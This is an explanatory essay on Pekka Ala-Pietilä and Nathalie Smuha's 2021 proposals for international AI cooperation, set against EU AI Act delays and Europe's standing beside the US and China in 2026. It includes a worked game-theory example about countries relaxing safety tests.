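If Ala-Pietilä was warning Europe not to regulate too early, the EU has partly conceded the point by postponing rules it had already passed. It has conceded much less if he meant that Europe should not regulate too much, because the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight are unchanged. Raposo (2026) makes this second complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She thinks the Act overregulates and sets excessive requirements for high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus only gave Brussels more time.

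Others think the EU is already giving up too much. In November 2025, civil society groups warned that heavy lobbying by technology companies and the simplification of AI rules endangered human rights. They were speaking at a consultation held by Michael O'Flaherty, the human rights commissioner of the Council of Europe, a rights organisation separate from the EU.

Magnus Brunner, an EU commissioner, still defends the Act for reasons similar to Ala-Pietilä's. According to Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026), he said that the Act provides the "guardrails" needed to build trust, and that Europe offers companies regulatory certainty. Moving the deadlines makes the claim about certainty harder to believe, particularly for companies that had prepared for the original dates.

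The question that Solow's formula left open is still unanswered. The main high-risk duties have not yet taken effect, so nobody can have measured how complying with them affects technological progress. So far, companies have faced only the cost of preparing for them and uncertainty about when they will apply.

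## How did he see Europe's position beside the United States and China?

No public remark by Ala-Pietilä about the United States or China has come to light. Neither country is named in the text of his 2021 chapter with Smuha, which is the best guide to his views on international competition in AI. He and Smuha thought the race itself was the problem and wanted countries to agree on common minimum rules. They did not rank Europe or explain how it could win.

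### What he said, and what others said

The IAPP digest of Ala-Pietilä's 2018 warning about overregulation does not name Europe's competitors. The eleven points that Aphaia recorded from his 2019 presentation do not mention the United States or China. He may well have discussed both countries elsewhere, since people in Brussels often compared Europe with them while he chaired the expert group.

Other people described Europe's policy as a "third way" between the American and Chinese approaches. The best-known slogan comes from Margrethe Vestager's 2019 confirmation hearing, shortly before she took charge of the Commission's digital policy. She mentioned a saying that China had all the data and the US all the money, according to Digital Watch's *Vestager promises EU ethical rules for AI*. European Parliament researchers gave the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, a version in which Europe has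 "all the purpose". There is no sign that Ala-Pietilä used either phrase. Vestager came closer to his known views when she promised at the same hearing to be careful not to over-regulate.

Ala-Pietilä and Smuha certainly knew that the United States and China were ahead in AI. In July 2020, while they were working on the chapter, the Carnegie Endowment's *Europe and AI* put the two countries "in the driver's seat". To support their description of the race, they cite *AI Superpowers*, Kai-Fu Lee's book about China and Silicon Valley. They also cite Donald Trump's 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, but as an example of a strategy that promises international cooperation.

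### Why a race could leave everyone worse off

Ala-Pietilä and Smuha point out that governments seek "leadership" in nearly every national AI strategy, often comparing themselves explicitly with rival states. They compete for researchers, companies, infrastructure and investment, and try to make their own standards global. Ala-Pietilä and Smuha do not think this competition must lead countries to sacrifice safety, but they worry about governments that believe they are in a finite game, with fixed winners and losers. Such a government may shield its own companies and ignore the harm its policies do abroad. If others respond in kind, the belief could become "a self-fulfilling prophecy" in which everyone eventually loses.

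The term comes from the philosopher James Carse, who distinguished finite games, which people play to win, from infinite games, which they play to keep playing. A government with an infinite mindset would aim for long-term growth and wellbeing instead of a final victory.

Ala-Pietilä and Smuha see a place for competition, cooperation and "coopetition", in which countries or companies do both, as when rival carmakers agree on a crash test and then compete for customers. But they think that even competitors need to cooperate beforehand on fair conditions. They call the result a level playing field, meaning common rules under which nobody can gain by lowering protection.

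In an invented example, countries A and B both require safety tests before companies can sell an AI system, and each is tempted to relax its tests so that its own companies can sell sooner. The table gives each country's yearly benefit, with A's first.

| | B keeps strict tests | B relaxes its tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps strict tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A relaxes its tests** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

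If B keeps its tests strict, A gets 4 by relaxing its own tests instead of 3 by staying strict. If B relaxes, A gets 2 by relaxing too, instead of 1. A therefore does better to relax in either case, and so does B. Both relax and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had stayed strict.

Now suppose they agree on common tests, and a country that relaxes them loses 2 because its companies can no longer export. If B stays strict, A gets 3 by staying strict and 2 by relaxing. If B relaxes, A gets 1 by staying strict and 0 by relaxing, so staying strict is now better in both cases. But the agreement works only if each country can check what the other is doing, which is why Ala-Pietilä and Smuha consider procedures for verifying a requirement at least as important as the requirement itself.

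The finite mindset makes such an agreement harder to reach. A government that cares only about beating its rival looks at the gap between their scores, which is zero whether both countries stay strict or both relax. It therefore sees no point in an agreement that would make both better off. A government with an infinite mindset also counts later years. It would gain 1 this year by relaxing first, but lose 1 every year after B follows.

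### What they proposed

Ala-Pietilä and Smuha thought most international initiatives focused too narrowly on AI systems. They also wanted minimum requirements for data and digital infrastructure, because AI systems depend on both.

The requirements for AI systems would include protecting human rights, having experts check accuracy where those rights are at stake, keeping records that independent auditors can use, and providing redress when something goes wrong. The same safeguards would apply to simple and sophisticated algorithms, so countries would not first have to agree on what counts as AI.

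They wanted countries to bring their rules on data ownership and privacy closer together and to agree on technical formats for data. They also wanted fairer access, because a few large companies or governments can hoard data and shut others out. They criticised countries that restrict data without good reason in the name of national security.

On digital infrastructure, which includes networks, data centres and cloud computing, they called for talks with the "gatekeepers" that control access, help for countries without basic connections, and common rules on security and environmental impact.

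Besides meeting these general requirements, countries would cooperate in particular areas. Some of this work would develop useful applications that markets neglect, such as better access to healthcare in poor countries. Other work would address dangers such as cyberattacks, disinformation and lethal military AI, where they thought governments were moving too slowly. Countries would also need to respond together to emergencies such as COVID-19.

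In a footnote on long-term risks, they mention research centres that are trying to build artificial general intelligence. They write that, however likely these centres are to succeed, the size of the risk "calls for a common global stance and vigilance". By 2021 Ala-Pietilä was willing to put his name to the view that the subject deserved attention, whatever he had thought during the expert group's dispute over it.

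To save time, Ala-Pietilä and Smuha preferred existing organisations to new ones. The Council of Europe would focus mainly on human rights, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on economic progress and trade. Their work would overlap, which wastes some effort but makes gaps less likely and stops any one body from monopolising the rules. The organisations would form a "network of networks" by sharing information and observing each other's meetings, as they had already begun to do. The OECD and the Council of Europe both had observers in Ala-Pietilä's expert group.

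A wide group of countries would agree on minimum requirements. Willing partners would go further among themselves without waiting for everyone, and others could join them later. The model was the EU, where some member states can cooperate more closely when others hesitate.

### What the plan offered Europe

Ala-Pietilä and Smuha described a role for Europe in writing the rules for AI but offered no strategy for catching up with the United States and China. They adopted the expert group's definition of trustworthy AI and credited the EU with starting to define what a trustworthy data environment requires. They also noted that governments that regulate first have an advantage in influencing what others do. Europe could use that advantage without having the best AI companies. A level playing field would also protect European companies from rivals that save money by cutting safeguards, though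 it would protect careful companies in other countries just as much.

The plan is weaker on dependence. Ala-Pietilä and Smuha saw that countries were buying more of their critical infrastructure abroad, and they wanted common requirements to make it safe, but they did not say that Europe should build its own. Csernatoni (2025) argues in *The EU's AI Power Play* that it should, and that it needs to invest more to secure its technological sovereignty. The two approaches are compatible, and the recommendations that Ala-Pietilä presented in 2019 did include European data infrastructure. But common requirements only protect a buyer from a bad product, and are little help if a foreign supplier or its government decides to stop sales.

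### Why would a leader accept common rules?

A country that expects to win has less reason to sign. Suppose that A, in the example above, is so far ahead that it would get 4 if both countries relaxed their tests and only 3 if both stayed strict. It would then lose by signing, even in the long run. Its government might also believe that the race will end, because whoever first builds a sufficiently powerful AI system will stay ahead for good. In that case, relaxing the tests would not hurt A later. Ala-Pietilä and Smuha say that everyone loses from a finite mindset in the long run, but they don't show it, and a country in the lead could reasonably disagree.

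They have a better answer on AI's dangers. They argue that no country can control these alone, because a harmful system built in one place can do damage in another, so rivals have to seek each other's help. Even the countries ahead in AI need that help, since their lead doesn't protect them from someone else's accident. But a government could accept this argument for cooperating to prevent disasters and still reject common rules on data or market access.

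Ala-Pietilä and Smuha also consider when an outsider would join a group of willing countries. If the group's work benefits outsiders anyway, an outsider will join only if:

benefits of joining − costs of joining > benefits of staying outside

If the group's work harms outsiders, the condition is:

costs of joining < harm from staying outside

An outsider may also boycott the group, if that costs less than joining it.

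The second condition gives Europe some leverage, because its market is large. The parliamentary researchers quoted by the Atlantic Council thought Europe could use that to make others adopt its data rules. But suppliers can also choose to do without a product's European users for a while. As of June 2026, Apple had not released Siri AI in the EU, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that nothing in the EU's Digital Markets Act prevented the release and that the decision was Apple's own.

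The US government has gone further and is urging other countries to avoid the EU's approach, as Axios (2026) reported in September. Virkkunen thought the difference was less "black and white", because American state laws and court cases often address the same concerns. If she is right, the United States may end up with similar safeguards without agreeing to common ones. That would help protect people, but the two sides would still lack the shared way of checking AI systems that Ala-Pietilä and Smuha wanted.

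### Europe's position in 2026

The United States and China are still ahead of Europe. The strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best downloadable model is Chinese, and it was only about three months behind the best closed models in December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Participants at a June 2026 roundtable held by the EU's Institute for Security Studies discussed how Chinese companies keep producing competitive models despite US export controls (EUISS, 2026).

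They also discussed whether China, unlike the United States, aims to spread AI through its economy on a large scale. If so, Europe will face strong competition even in applying AI, where the Finnish programme Ala-Pietilä chaired had aimed to lead.

A lack of money is a large part of Europe's problem. In April 2025, Mika Ruokonen, who wrote a report on AI in European industry for Sitra before Ala-Pietilä became its chairman, told LUT University that Western European companies spent 45% to 70% less on AI and IT than American ones, depending on the sector. He said that more than 90% of the funding for large language models since 2022 had gone to developers outside Europe. Europe had a fair share of the market in AI chips and services, he said, but was not self-sufficient in cloud infrastructure or supercomputing.

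The EU has responded with much larger plans than it had in Ala-Pietilä's time. When his group first met, the Commission hoped for €20 billion of AI investment a year. Its newer InvestAI initiative aims for €200 billion in total, according to the Finnish Government (2025). In CSIS's *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli*, Sioli describes "AI factories" that offer services using computing power available in the EU, with larger "gigafactories" to follow. These are still plans, and Agence Europe's *Valdis Dombrovskis warns that EU must “catch up” on artificial intelligence* reports that Dombrovskis, the economy commissioner, thinks the EU still has to "catch up".

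Europe has a stronger position as a writer of rules, but that position may be weakening. Csernatoni thinks the EU's recent turn towards deregulation could damage its credibility with other countries, which Ala-Pietilä and Smuha's plan relied on.

### International cooperation since 2021

Some cooperation has followed the route they recommended. In May 2024 the Council of Europe, one of the existing organisations they had discussed, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, which Euronews noted is also open to countries outside Europe. The EU has also worked with individual partners. In June 2026 Virkkunen was about to sign a digital cooperation agreement with Brazil, according to Axios.

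Governments at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 could not agree on global governance, according to *Regulate or stagnate* (2025), from the European Council on Foreign Relations. Their final statement only acknowledged a need for cooperation, and the United States would not accept even that.

The United States has been readier to talk to China directly. After a summit in September 2026, it announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump said afterwards that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said humans must always take part in military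 decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in any written statement released after the talks. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen on 19 November, as Ilkka-Pohjalainen's *Valkoinen talo* (2026) reported.

This is roughly what Ala-Pietilä and Smuha would have expected. They thought rivals could most easily cooperate against shared dangers. They also warned that countries with different values would reach narrower agreements, which could collapse when either side's interests changed. That risk is greater when a promise has no details or written text.

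They were less successful in predicting, or at least recommending, where the cooperation would take place. Junhua Zhu, writing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, reports that the United States and China are negotiating bilateral frameworks for AI standards while multilateral ones lose importance. China hopes to set standards rather than follow other countries'. If the two countries settle technical standards themselves, European companies may have to meet standards that Europe had no say in.
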